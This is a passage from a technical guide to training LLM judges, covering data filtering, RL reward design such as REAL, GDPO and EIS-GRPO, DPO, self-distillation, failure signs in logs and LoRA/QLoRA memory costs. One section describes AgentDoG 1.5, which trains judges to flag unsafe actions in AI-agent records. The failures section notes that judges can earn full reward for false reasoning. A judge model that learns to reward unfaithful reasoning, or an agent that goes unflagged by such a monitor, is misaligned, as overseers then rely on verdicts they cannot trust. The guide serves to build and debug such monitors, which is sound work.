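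The builder can drop the surplus at random, but it is better to have the teacher judge every pair in both orders and keep only the pairs it judges correctly both times. This also removes pairs that the teacher got right only because of the order. The builder can then use one judgment from each pair, with half the pairs in each order. Swapping the letters A and B in a finished trace is riskier, because the trace may also contain phrases that depend on the order, such as "the second response" or "unlike the previous answer".

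### Labels from the design of the data: AgentDoG 1.5

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, applies a similar procedure to safety. Its judges read the full record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the agent did anything unsafe. A more detailed version also identifies where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow.

The team decided each record's label before generating the text, so it didn't need humans to label each one. For each record, the generator picks a source of risk, a type of failure, a type of harm, and whether the agent will handle the risk or fall for it. A model then writes the whole interaction. The same scenario can appear in a safe and an unsafe version, which makes it harder for the judge to treat a suspicious topic as proof of unsafe behaviour. Automatic checks remove records whose events don't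 match their labels.

GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning traces. The team thinned out common risks and kept rare ones when the evidence for their labels was clear. It then reduced the pool to about 1,000 examples by estimating the effect of each one on the judge. The estimate uses a small set of target cases *Q*, each with a right and a wrong judgment:

$$s(z) = g_z^{\top} g_{\text{guard}}, \qquad g_{\text{guard}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \hat\pi_q \,(g_q^{+} - g_q^{-})$$

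Here *g*_z is the gradient of the loss on a training example *z*, which determines how training on *z* would change the model's weights. The gradients *g*⁺ and *g*⁻ belong to the right and wrong judgments of a target case. A high score *s*(*z*) means that training on *z* should make right judgments more likely relative to wrong ones. The factor π̂ is the model's current preference for the right judgment, so cases that the model can almost handle already get more weight, and risks that the model misses completely get little.

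The judge that gives only a safe-or-unsafe verdict was trained without RL, so its scores reflect supervised training alone. That training raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 81.0% to 92.2% on R-Judge, an existing safety benchmark, and from 45.9% to 72.4% on ATBench. GPT-5.4 scored 93.3% on R-Judge and 73.7% on ATBench. R-Judge is the fairer test because ATBench uses the same risk categories and much the same generator as the training data. The evaluation doesn't include a judge trained on 1,000 randomly chosen examples, so the value of the elaborate selection is unclear.

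### Why the best supervised checkpoint may be a poor start for RL

The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out pairs may not be the best choice, because it may improve less during RL. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on logic puzzles with different versions of the SFT loss, then gave all of them identical RL. The rankings changed considerably after RL. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version that trained only on tokens to which the model already assigned high probability was the best after SFT but the worst after RL, below ordinary SFT. Accuracy with many attempts per puzzle and accuracy by majority vote didn't reliably predict the final ranking either.

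Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the student learning from a teacher's text in SFT but from its own text in RL. Suppose that after an opening step A, the teacher writes B with probability 0.9 and then C with probability 0.8, so it writes both 72% of the time. If the student's probabilities are only 0.1 and 0.2, it does so 2% of the time. SFT on the teacher's text makes the student more likely to write A, but during RL it seldom follows A with the steps that made A useful.

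Their remedy, PEAR, gives each token in the supervised data a weight based on how likely the student is to write the rest of the text:

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

Here π_θ is the student, π_β is the teacher, *T* is the length of the text and γ is a discount just below 1. In the example, the weight of A would be about 0.02/0.72, or 0.03. In practice, Zhang and colleagues limit the effect of each token, so two unlikely tokens reduce the weight only to about 0.85. Only a long unlikely continuation brings it close to zero.

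After identical RL, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 41% accuracy on mathematics benchmarks with PEAR and 35% with ordinary SFT. A 1.5B Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output averaged 39% with PEAR and 14% with SFT. The team attributes this larger gain to a larger mismatch between the style the model had learned and the new training data, which Qwen3-8B wrote. PEAR needs the teacher's token probabilities, which commercial models often don't provide, but probabilities from another open model worked as a substitute on the puzzles.

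These experiments are good evidence that accuracy after SFT can be misleading, but they don't show that stopping earlier is better, because they compared loss functions rather than early and late checkpoints from one run. None of the models was a judge, either. Kang and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhang and colleagues, come closer to the question of when to stop. They found that repeating examples and using very similar ones can raise scores after SFT while leaving less for RL to improve. Chu and colleagues' finding that RL couldn't rescue an overtrained checkpoint also suggests that too much SFT can limit what RL achieves. But stopping very early is also risky, because responses may still be at their longest.

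The most dependable test is to run RL briefly from two or three checkpoints and compare the results on held-out pairs. One of the candidates should be the model without supervised training, since training on Think-J's full traces and on the video traces both led to worse results than RL alone.

### Signs of too much supervised training

A check that takes less compute can narrow down the candidate checkpoints first. From each one, the builder samples eight judgments per pair on a few hundred held-out pairs, using the same sampling settings as RL, and looks for three warning signs.

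**Near-identical rollouts.** If all eight traces list the same criteria in the same order and make the same comparisons, GRPO has almost no differences to reinforce. Varied rollouts don't prove that a checkpoint is healthy, though. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Llama's outputs were more varied than Qwen's, but Llama generalized less well to new problems. Much of its variety came from reasoning that didn't support the answers.

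Groups with no spread of reward are either all right or all wrong, and the builder should count the two kinds separately. All-right groups naturally become more common as accuracy improves, and the remedy is harder pairs in RL. An increase in all-wrong groups is a worse sign, because it suggests that the judge has become confident in wrong answers. A moderate loss of spread is no reason for alarm, since CE-RM's warm start cut the variance of its scores by more than a third and RL still improved the judge.

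Long runs of words in a judge's output that also occur in the training traces suggest memorisation, although the required format accounts for some repetition. Phrases that don't fit the case are stronger evidence, such as a criterion about medical accuracy in the judgment of a poem, or a remark that the arithmetic is correct when neither response contains any.

These signs follow from how GRPO works, but there is little direct evidence on how well they predict a judge's final accuracy. The short RL run provides another sign. If the reward levels off within a few dozen steps while accuracy on held-out pairs stays flat, more RL is unlikely to help. Rahman and colleagues advise using the remaining compute for the training that comes before RL.

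## Running reinforcement learning from the supervised checkpoint

RL uses the supervised checkpoint both as the model to train and as the frozen reference for the KL penalty. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is usually lower than in SFT. Yu and colleagues cut theirs from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁶, and *JudgePanel* halved its rate to 5 × 10⁻⁷. RL updates are noisier than SFT updates because each is estimated from a few sampled judgments, so large steps could undo what the judge learned in SFT.

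A better checkpoint usually leads to a better final judge, though RL narrows the gap. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the same RL from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from CompassJudger-7B, a judge that other developers had already trained on written judgments. Averaged over three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 35.9 to 46.0 and CompassJudger from 43.6 to 50.4, so CompassJudger's lead shrank from 7.7 points to 4.4.

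The builder also removes pairs that the checkpoint always or never judges correctly. Zeng and colleagues did this once, before RL began, but a fixed selection goes out of date as the judge improves. Dynamic sampling repeats the check during training and discards any group of rollouts that are all right or all wrong. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a judge that gives scores, measuring the Pearson correlation with reference scores, multiplied by 100. Training only on mixed groups gave 67.2, against 65.5 with no filter. Oddly, removing only the all-right groups (65.3) or only the all-wrong ones (65.6) made almost no difference, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

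### Right or wrong, plus a term for format

Many recipes add a term for format to the right-or-wrong reward. For J4R, Xu, Zhou and colleagues used

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{verdict} = \text{label}] + \begin{cases} +0.5 & \text{if the format is correct} \\ -0.5 & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

With these values, a correctly formatted judgment with the wrong verdict earns 0.5, the same as a badly formatted one with the right verdict, as long as the program can still read the verdict. A larger format term would reward formatting more than accuracy.

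After a warm start, the format reward usually has no effect, because every rollout in a group earns it and GRPO cancels any bonus the whole group shares. The exceptions are judges with an elaborate output structure, such as JudgePanel.

### Scores need a reward that respects distance

A right-or-wrong reward works when the judge chooses between two responses, but it works badly when the judge gives a score. If the reference score is 5, answers of 4 and 1 both get a reward of 0, even though 4 is nearly right and 1 is badly wrong.

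An alternative to a right-or-wrong reward is the negative squared error, −(*y* − *y*\*)², where *y* is the judge's score and *y*\* the reference. If the reference is 5, a score of 4 gets a reward of −1 and a score of 1 gets −16. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried this on a Mistral 7B judge after SFT. It raised the average correlation only from 63.2 to 63.4, while a right-or-wrong reward raised it to 64.1. They also saw correlation collapse during training with each reward.

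They trace the problem to the warm start. A well-prepared judge already answers 5 in most of its rollouts for such a response, so those rollouts earn the same reward under either rule, and RL can't tell a trace that strongly supports the 5 from one that barely does. REAL therefore computes the reward from the probabilities the judge gives to every possible score at the end of its trace *c*:

$$\hat y = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,\pi_\theta(k \mid x, c), \qquad r = -(\hat y - y^*)^2 + \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, c)$$

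Here ŷ is the probability-weighted average score, and λ, normally 1, sets the weight of an extra reward for making the reference score likely. Suppose the reference score is 5, and after one trace the judge gives a probability of 0.9 to 5 and 0.1 to 4. Then ŷ is 4.9 and the reward is −0.01 − 0.11, or −0.12. After another trace, the judge gives 0.6 to 5 and 0.4 to 3, so ŷ is 4.2 and the reward is −0.64 − 0.51, or −1.15. The most likely score is 5 in both cases, but RL now favours the first trace.

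Squared error also suits these judges because researchers evaluate them by correlation with reference scores. Correlation is calculated over many scores, so it can't serve as the reward for one judgment. But the prediction that minimises squared error, the expected reference score given the input and the trace, also maximises Pearson correlation. Maximising correlation doesn't necessarily minimise squared error, since a judge whose scores are all two points too high can still have a perfect correlation.

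The reward now depends directly on the model's weights, so the gradient has two parts. One raises the probability of traces with above-average rewards, as in ordinary RL. The other adjusts the final score itself, as in supervised training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained on about 100,000 scored responses with written rubrics. The table shows the correlations for Mistral 7B:

| Training | Feedback Bench | FLASK | Vicuna Bench | MT-Bench | Average |
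|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with a squared-error loss | 93.9 | 50.7 | 56.2 | 52.1 | 63.2 |
| Then RL, right or wrong | 93.7 | 51.6 | 58.0 | 52.9 | 64.1 |
| Then REAL | 93.2 | 56.0 | 63.3 | 59.3 | 67.9 |

REAL improved results on the three less familiar benchmarks but not on Feedback Bench, which comes from the same source as the training data. With Qwen3-32B, REAL raised the average from 62.6 after SFT to 71.0.

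Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute REAL's gains to the combination of the new reward and the two-part gradient. Their ablation suggests that the reward contributed most of the gain, since switching off the supervised part of the gradient lowered the average only from 67.9 to 67.3. A builder could get most of the benefit by changing the reward in an ordinary RL program. The warm start mattered more. Without it, after only a brief stage to teach the format, REAL raised Mistral from 52.1 to 58.8, still below the 63.2 that SFT reached without any RL.

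### Adding several rewards together

JudgePanel's output is a debate. A single 14B model writes the parts of several speakers, who each give a verdict and then discuss the case if they disagree. A final judge decides if they still can't agree. For the warm start, the developers had a panel of larger models hold such debates about pairs from Chatbot Arena and kept about 8,500 that reached the labelled verdict. RL then used four rewards:

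- **Outcome.** A right verdict earns 1. A wrong one earns 0.7 if most speakers were right just before the final decision, 0.5 if most were right at the start, and 0.3 if at least one was.
- **Discussion.** A debate in which someone changes their verdict and the panel ends up right earns 1. One that changes nobody's verdict earns 0.3.
- **Efficiency.** The score runs from 1, for speakers who agree at once and are right, down to −0.3, for a discussion that turns a correct majority into a wrong verdict.
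- **Format.** The score depends on how many of the required sections and fields are present.

Applying GRPO to the sum of the rewards lets the reward with the widest spread dominate. Suppose four rollouts have outcome rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and discussion rewards of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. The totals are 1.3, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and the advantages are +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. The first rollout has a better discussion than the second, but its advantage is only about 0.2 higher.

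JudgePanel's developers instead used a method called GDPO, which normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k \,\frac{R_{k,i} - \text{mean}(R_k)}{\text{std}(R_k)}$$

In the example, each reward now contributes +1 or −1 times its weight. With weights of 5 for the outcome and 2 for the discussion, the sums are 7, 3, −3 and −7. GDPO then rescales the sums over the whole batch. If the batch held only these four rollouts, the advantages would be +1.30, +0.56, −0.56 and −1.30, and the better discussion would add 0.74 to the advantage. The weights therefore control how much each reward counts, whatever its original scale. However, normalising also enlarges trivial differences. If seven rollouts follow the format perfectly and one has a small slip, the slip gets −2.65, the same as a complete breakdown would.

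The weights also change during training. Every five steps, the program compares each reward's average with a target and raises the weight of any reward that falls short. If the outcome reward averages 0.75 against a target of 0.95, its weight rises from 5 to 5.35. Weights fall very slowly once a reward passes its target, so the balance shifts almost entirely because lagging rewards gain weight.

| Training of Qwen3-14B | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
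|---|---|---|
| SFT on debates | 89.5 | 83.8 |
| Then GRPO on the total, fixed weights | 87.5 | 84.0 |
| Then GRPO on the total, changing weights | 90.0 | 85.6 |
| Then separate normalising, fixed weights | 89.7 | 85.0 |
| Then separate normalising, changing weights | 91.3 | 87.5 |

Plain GRPO on the total reward left the judge 2 points below the SFT checkpoint on RewardBench. Normalising each reward separately recovered that loss, and the changing reward weights brought most of the gain over the SFT checkpoint. The comparison has no run with a right-or-wrong reward alone, so it doesn't establish that four rewards are better than one. The recipe also looks fragile, because removing the discussion, efficiency or format reward lowered RewardBench accuracy to between 88.2 and 89.0, below the SFT checkpoint each time. The format reward probably mattered because the program can't compute the other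 rewards unless it finds each speaker's verdict.

### Treating both orders of a pair as one question

Position bias often remains after a warm start. CompassJudger-7B changed its verdict on 31% of JudgeBench pairs when Xu, Zhou and colleagues swapped the order of the responses. Training on both orders doesn't fully solve this, because GRPO treats them as unrelated prompts. A judge that always picks the first response gets every rollout right in one order and every rollout wrong in the other. Since the rewards for each prompt don't vary, the judge learns nothing from either.

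J4R's method, Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO), links the two. It samples half of the rollouts in each order and adds two advantages together:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}_{\text{both orders}}}{\text{std}_{\text{both orders}}} + \frac{R_i - \text{mean}_{\text{same order}}}{\text{std}_{\text{same order}}}$$

For the judge that always picks the first response, the shared term is +1 for every rollout in one order and −1 for every rollout in the other, so training discourages the habit exactly where it causes mistakes. In a milder case, a judge is right in four out of four rollouts in the easy order and in one out of four in the hard order:

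| Rollout | Separate groups | EIS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Right, easy order | 0 | +0.77 |
| Right, hard order | +1.73 | +2.51 |
| Wrong, hard order | −0.58 | −1.87 |

J1's stricter reward scheme also depends on both orders, but it gives a reward only when both verdicts are right. EIS-GRPO keeps the reward for each verdict and changes only what the program compares it with.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues trained CompassJudger-7B on about 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to mathematics and reading-comprehension problems. They tested it on JudgeBench and on their own ReasoningJudgeBench, which has 1,483 pairs. The third column can be calculated from the first two, because a judge whose verdict changes when the answers are swapped is right in exactly one of the two orders.

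| Training | JudgeBench, right in both orders | JudgeBench, verdict flips | JudgeBench, right in one order on average | ReasoningJudgeBench, right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 31.1 | 64.7 | 37.7 |
| GRPO, one order per pair | 52.0 | 26.6 | 65.3 | 41.3 |
| GRPO, both orders separately, twice the training | 51.7 | 22.3 | 62.9 | 42.0 |
| Shared advantage only | 49.1 | 30.6 | 64.4 | 38.0 |
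| EIS-GRPO | 56.9 | 18.9 | 66.3 | 45.0 |

EIS-GRPO beat plain GRPO by 4.9 points on JudgeBench and 3.7 on ReasoningJudgeBench for about the same training time. Most of that gain comes from the judge more often giving the same verdict when the two responses swap places. With the responses in a single order, accuracy rose only 1.6 points over the untrained judge on JudgeBench and 1.4 on ReasoningJudgeBench. A builder who already runs every comparison in both orders and discards disagreements will mainly get fewer discarded pairs.

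The method needs large groups of rollouts. With 16 rollouts per pair, its accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench was 40.9, below plain GRPO with 32, and using 64 was no better than 32. The narrow training data also lowered CompassJudger's accuracy on HHH, a benchmark of helpfulness and safety, from 83.3 to 77.8.

### DPO on the pairs that the filter rejected

Direct preference optimisation can replace GRPO in the second stage, and the program can generate all the pairs of right and wrong judgments before training starts.

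Yu and colleagues used it to make something of the pairs that a supervised filter throws away. GPT-4o judged each pair in both orders. If it was right both times, the judgment went into SFT, together with some ordinary chat data. The remaining pairs were harder, so Yu and colleagues saved them until SFT had finished. The new judge then wrote six judgments for each, and a program matched right ones with wrong ones. For a right judgment *j*⁺ and a wrong one *j*⁻, the loss is

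$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(j^+)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(j^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(j^-)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(j^-)}\right]\right) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(j^+)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term falls as the right judgment gains probability relative to the wrong one, with the SFT checkpoint as the baseline. It depends only on the difference, so it can fall even while both judgments become less likely. The second term, with α = 0.2, guards against that by rewarding the right judgment's own probability.

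With 20,000 examples in each stage, the 32B judge scored 87.7 on RewardBench after SFT and 92.7 after DPO. DPO applied directly to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reached 91.8, so starting from the SFT checkpoint added about 0.9 points. That may understate the benefit of SFT, because the judgments used to train the DPO-only run also seem to have come from the SFT model. Doubling the DPO data to 40,000 examples made little difference.

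Which model writes the training judgments seems to matter a great deal. Xu, Zhou and colleagues also trained CompassJudger-7B with DPO, but on judgments from Llama-3.1-70B, and its JudgeBench accuracy fell from 49.1 to 46.6. SFT on the same teacher's judgments lowered it to 42.9. Yu and colleagues' pairs came from the judge's own lineage, so training reweighted judgments it was already likely to write.

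DPO is simpler to run than GRPO, but the judgments it trains on become outdated as the model changes. Saha and colleagues got better results by generating a new set for a second round. The rejected pairs also need inspection, since GPT-4o will have failed on some because they were hard and on others because the label was wrong.

### Learning from written reasons

Many preference datasets include a sentence or two from the annotator explaining why one response is better. These explanations often include the criterion that decided the choice, but a right-or-wrong reward doesn't use them. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train a judge token by token.

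The same model acts as student and teacher. The student sees the prompt and the two responses and writes a judgment. The teacher reads that judgment with the annotator's reason *z* added to its prompt, and gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t \in M} \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, z)\big)$$

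Here *s*ₜ is all of the student's input and output before token *t*, and *M* is the set of positions counted in the loss. The student is not given *z*, so it has to learn to choose suitable criteria without it. The signal is strongest at the tokens where the judge names a criterion, which made up 0.4% of the text that Hong and colleagues analysed but 11.1% of the loss.

The teacher's extra knowledge can concentrate its prediction on one word or spread it over several. In one example, an annotator had called a response "difficult to read", and the teacher became certain that the next criterion should be "Readability". In another, the student gave "Originality" a probability of 0.83 as a criterion for a story, but the annotator had stressed verifiable facts, and the teacher spread its probability over words such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity". Hong and colleagues suspect that the first kind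 of prediction makes the student memorise one word, while the second teaches it the underlying idea. They distinguish the two by the entropy shift, which is the student's uncertainty about the next token minus the teacher's, and train only on the 30% of positions where the shift is lowest.

They compared this with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. These are the scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct:

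| Training | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, chat | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench 2, factuality | RewardBench 2, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 85.8 | 74.1 | 74.8 | 71.8 | 87.4 |
| Self-distillation, all positions | 85.5 | 76.7 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 81.4 |
| Self-distillation, selected positions | 87.8 | 80.5 | 77.2 | 79.2 | 84.2 |

Self-distillation did better where the choice of criterion decides the verdict, and RL did better on RewardBench 2's mathematics questions, where the criterion is obvious and checking is the hard part. The selection rule also affected the results, with the chosen 30% averaging 82.5 over both benchmarks, compared with 79.6 for a random 30% and 79.2 for the 30% with the highest shifts. However, Hong and colleagues compared different fractions on the same benchmarks they report, so 82.5 may be slightly too high.

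The comparison with RL is also uneven, because only the self-distilled judges were trained with the annotators' reasons. Wang and colleagues, who rewarded sound reasons as well as right verdicts, reached 87.1 on RM-Bench with a 30B judge, 0.7 points below the self-distilled result. Much of the advantage may therefore come from using the reasons, whatever the training method. Hong and colleagues also started from instruction-tuned models with no supervised training on judgments, so it is unknown how well self-distillation works after such training.

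### Failures and how they appear in the logs

The blogger kalomaze points out in *GRPO Judge Experiments* that most public examples of GRPO use mathematics problems with clear answers and don't show realistic failures. Four problems are worth watching for when training a judge.

If reward falls late in training, the builder should first check how many outputs hit the length limit. If that share is rising, the judge is reaching the limit before it gives a verdict, as probably happened in RM-R1's RL-only run. If it isn't, the updates may be too large, and the usual remedy is to restart from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. Dynamic sampling can make the reward look misleadingly steady because it keeps only groups with mixed rewards, so the program should record the average reward before it discards any groups. Overfitting shows up as rising training reward and falling held-out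 accuracy, but only if the held-out pairs are not also in the training set. In HelpSteer3, Hong and colleagues found that about 918 of 1,553 validation pairs also appeared in the training set.

**Length that explodes or shrinks.** GRPO's usual loss averages over the tokens in each output, so training discourages long mistakes less than short ones. A wrong judgment with an advantage of −1 receives −0.005 per token if it has 200 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. In the logs, wrong judgments lengthen faster than right ones. Shrinking traces are harder to interpret. RM-R1's warm-started judge shortened its traces early on without harm, and J4R averages only 270 tokens on JudgeBench. A drop is more worrying if the judge has stopped quoting or checking the responses.

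During reinforcement learning, the judge may come to favour one verdict position. On a balanced set, it should choose the first response about half the time. A share of 65% is a clear warning, but 50% doesn't prove that the judge works, since guessing gives the same result. At every checkpoint, the builder should run some held-out pairs in both orders and record how often the judge's preferred response changes.

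**The reasoning may contradict the verdict.** If the trace contains scores, a program can check whether the judge picked the response with the higher total. If it doesn't, the builder can remove the verdict from a sample of traces and ask another model to guess it from the reasoning. Frequent mismatches mean the judge is basing its verdicts on something other than its written reasoning.

Neither check detects false reasoning that supports the right verdict. JudgePanel includes a debate about two short programs in which one speaker changes sides, largely because program A supposedly mishandles negative numbers. A explicitly tests for negative numbers, but it lacks a different check and so returns 2 for the inputs 5 and 2, when the correct answer is −1. The panel chose the right program, so a rollout like this one would earn full marks for both outcome and discussion. Detecting the faulty reasoning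 would require reading the traces or using a reward that evaluates the reasons.

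## How low-rank adaptation works and what it saves

Full fine-tuning of an 8B judge takes well over 100 GB of GPU memory, because training has to store several numbers for every weight it changes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), proposed by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them instead. This cuts the memory for an 8B judge to about 17 GB, before counting the text being processed. It reduces training time much less, especially in RL, where the judge can spend most of each step writing judgments.

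### A small addition to a frozen matrix

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, each of which multiplies a list of numbers *x* from the layer before. LoRA leaves such a matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, where *r* is the rank. *A* reduces the input to *r* numbers, and *B* expands them to the size of the output. Training changes only *A* and *B*.

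A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. The number of weights in *A* and *B* is proportional to the rank. At rank 16, they have 16 × 4,096 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the original.

The constant α scales the low-rank update. Dividing it by *r* lets a builder change the rank without searching for a new learning rate. Hu, Shen and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and kept it there.

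Training starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*. Their product is zero, so the judge begins as an exact copy of the original model. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each is proportional to the other. With only *B* at zero, the first update changes *B*, and the second begins to change *A*.

After training, the builder can merge the adapter into the model by adding (α/*r*)*BA* to *W*. The merged judge has the same size and speed as the original model, and subtracting the same product recovers *W*. The builder can also store the adapter separately. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, a rank-4 adapter on two matrices per layer took 35 MB, compared with 350 GB for the whole model. A builder with separate judges for safety and search relevance could keep one base model and two small adapter files. Merging makes it harder to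 serve both judges at once, because each merged judge needs its own full set of weights.

### The memory sum for an 8B model

Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, one of the gradient and one of its square. A common set-up for full fine-tuning needs:

- 2 bytes for the weight in 16-bit precision
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight
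- 8 bytes for Adam's two averages

That makes 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB for 8 billion weights. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives the same figure as a rule of thumb. Other set-ups need less. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts full fine-tuning of a 65B model at more than 780 GB, about 12 bytes per weight.

With LoRA, the frozen weights take only 2 bytes each, or 16 GB in total. An adapter with 0.78% as many weights as the model has about 62 million, which take 1 GB at 16 bytes each. Hu, Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern on GPT-3, where LoRA cut training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, almost exactly the size of the frozen model. Lowering the rank therefore saves very little memory, because the adapter is already a small part of the total.

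RL usually needs two more copies of the model. One is the frozen reference for the KL penalty, and the other is used by the generation engine, a separate program that generates rollouts quickly. The table shows the total memory, in gigabytes, for an 8B judge. The figures in the last column are for frozen weights stored in 4 bits each.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA on 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
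| Model weights | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Gradients, precise copy, Adam averages | 112 | 1 (with the adapter) | 1 (with the adapter) |
| **Supervised stage** | **128** | **17** | **5** |
| Reference model | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy for generation | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| **RL stage** | **160** | **33** | **9** |

These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that training keeps for computing gradients. Activations take more memory as the text gets longer, and a judge's input can be long because it often contains two full responses. In *LoGRA* (2026), LoRA training of a 1.5B model in RL peaked at 13.4 GiB without generation, although the model's 16-bit weights take only about 3 GB. The paper's proposed method, which compresses the gradients instead of training adapters, peaked at 8.7 GiB.

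Gradient checkpointing reduces activation memory by discarding most activations and recomputing them when needed. For a 7B model trained on one sequence at a time, Dettmers and colleagues found that it cut the memory for what they call input gradients from 567 MB to 18 MB. The adapter's own weights took 26 MB and the 4-bit base model took 5,048 MB. A builder who runs out of memory during the supervised stage should therefore turn on checkpointing or shorten the inputs before lowering the rank.

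### Storing the frozen weights in 4 bits

QLoRA, a method from Dettmers and colleagues, trains a 16-bit adapter on top of frozen weights stored in 4 bits each. It splits the frozen weights into blocks of 64, divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block, and rounds the result to the nearest of 16 fixed levels. For example, if the largest absolute value in a block is 0.08, a weight of 0.02 scales to 0.25. The nearest level is about 0.246, which converts back to about 0.0197 when the model uses the weight.

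The levels are closer together near zero, because trained weights roughly follow a normal distribution and most are small. This format is called NF4. Each block also has a scaling constant, which adds half a bit per weight. QLoRA compresses these constants too, which reduces the overhead to 0.127 bits per weight and saves a further 0.37 GB on an 8B model. QLoRA can also move Adam's averages to the computer's main memory when a long sequence causes a brief spike in memory use.

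Real models shrink less than the calculation predicts when quantized to 4 bits, probably because some parts stay in 16 bits. *QeRL* (2025) lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 15.2 GB in 16 bits and 5.7 GB in NF4, so a reasonable allowance for an 8B model is about 6 GB instead of 4 GB.

NF4 slows the model down because GPUs can't multiply NF4 numbers directly, so the program has to convert the weights back to 16 bits for every multiplication. QeRL compares NF4 with NVFP4, a 4-bit format with faster software support on recent Nvidia GPUs. All three rows below use LoRA with GRPO on the 7B model. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

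| Frozen weights | Size | Training speed, batch of 8 | GSM8K before RL | GSM8K after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 15.2 GB | 1.0 | 76.3 | 88.1 |
| NF4 | 5.7 GB | 0.7 | 70.5 | 85.0 |
| NVFP4 | 5.9 GB | 1.2 | 73.4 | 88.5 |

With NF4, each training step took about 1.4 times as long, and the trained model scored 3.1 points lower. A 3B model, however, scored 76.1 after RL in both 16-bit and NF4, and Dettmers and colleagues also found no drop in performance with NF4 in supervised training. NF4 is a sensible choice when the 16-bit weights don't fit in memory, but not as a way to save time. NVFP4 looks better on every measure except size, though its 0.4-point lead over 16-bit weights is too small to mean much.

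### Why RL stays slow

LoRA speeds up each update only moderately. Backpropagation still has to pass through all the frozen matrices in the later layers to reach the adapters in the early ones. LoRA saves time by not computing gradients for the frozen weights, a step that takes about a third of the arithmetic in full fine-tuning. On GPT-3, LoRA raised training speed from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU, so the same work took 25% less time.

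In RL, even that saving applies to only a small part of the work. *QATFactory* (2026) timed GRPO on Qwen3-8B-Base with mathematics problems. Generating the rollouts took 37.5 of the 41.8 seconds in each step. If LoRA cut the remaining 4.4 seconds by a quarter, the step would be 1.1 seconds shorter, or less than 3%. Using NVFP4 weights saved much more, reducing the step to 34.0 seconds, because it sped up generation.

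Generation may take up a smaller share of a judge's time than these figures suggest. Mathematical solutions tend to be long, whereas J1's and J4R's traces typically run to a few hundred tokens. A judge also processes a lot of input for each token it generates, and input is faster to process because the GPU handles it all at once.

Memory also affects generation speed. The engine generates many judgments in parallel and keeps intermediate results for their tokens in the KV cache. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cache takes about 0.13 MB per token, so a judgment with 4,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output needs about 0.66 GB. An engine with 20 GB free for the cache can generate about 30 such judgments at once, or more if several rollouts share the same input.

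*EpiLoRA* (2026) shows how the second copy of the weights uses up this space. With separate 16-bit copies for training and generation, LoRA training of Qwen3.5-9B ran out of memory on a 48 GB GPU at every setting tried. For Qwen3.8-27B, the two copies came to 101 GiB and could not fit on an 80 GB GPU. Storing the weights in 8 bits made room for two copies. Letting the trainer and the engine share a single copy freed more memory for the cache. They can share a copy with LoRA because neither program changes the frozen weights.

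LoRA also reduces the amount of data transferred after each update. Full fine-tuning requires sending all 16 GB of new weights to the engine, while a 62-million-weight adapter is only about 125 MB.

### The reference model is already in memory

When RL uses a KL penalty, LoRA also removes the need for a second copy of the weights. Full fine-tuning needs that copy to serve as the reference model. With LoRA, the program can get the reference model's probabilities by skipping the *BA* term and running the same text through *W* alone. This saves 16 GB for an 8B judge, but it doesn't save time, because the program still has to run the text through the model twice.

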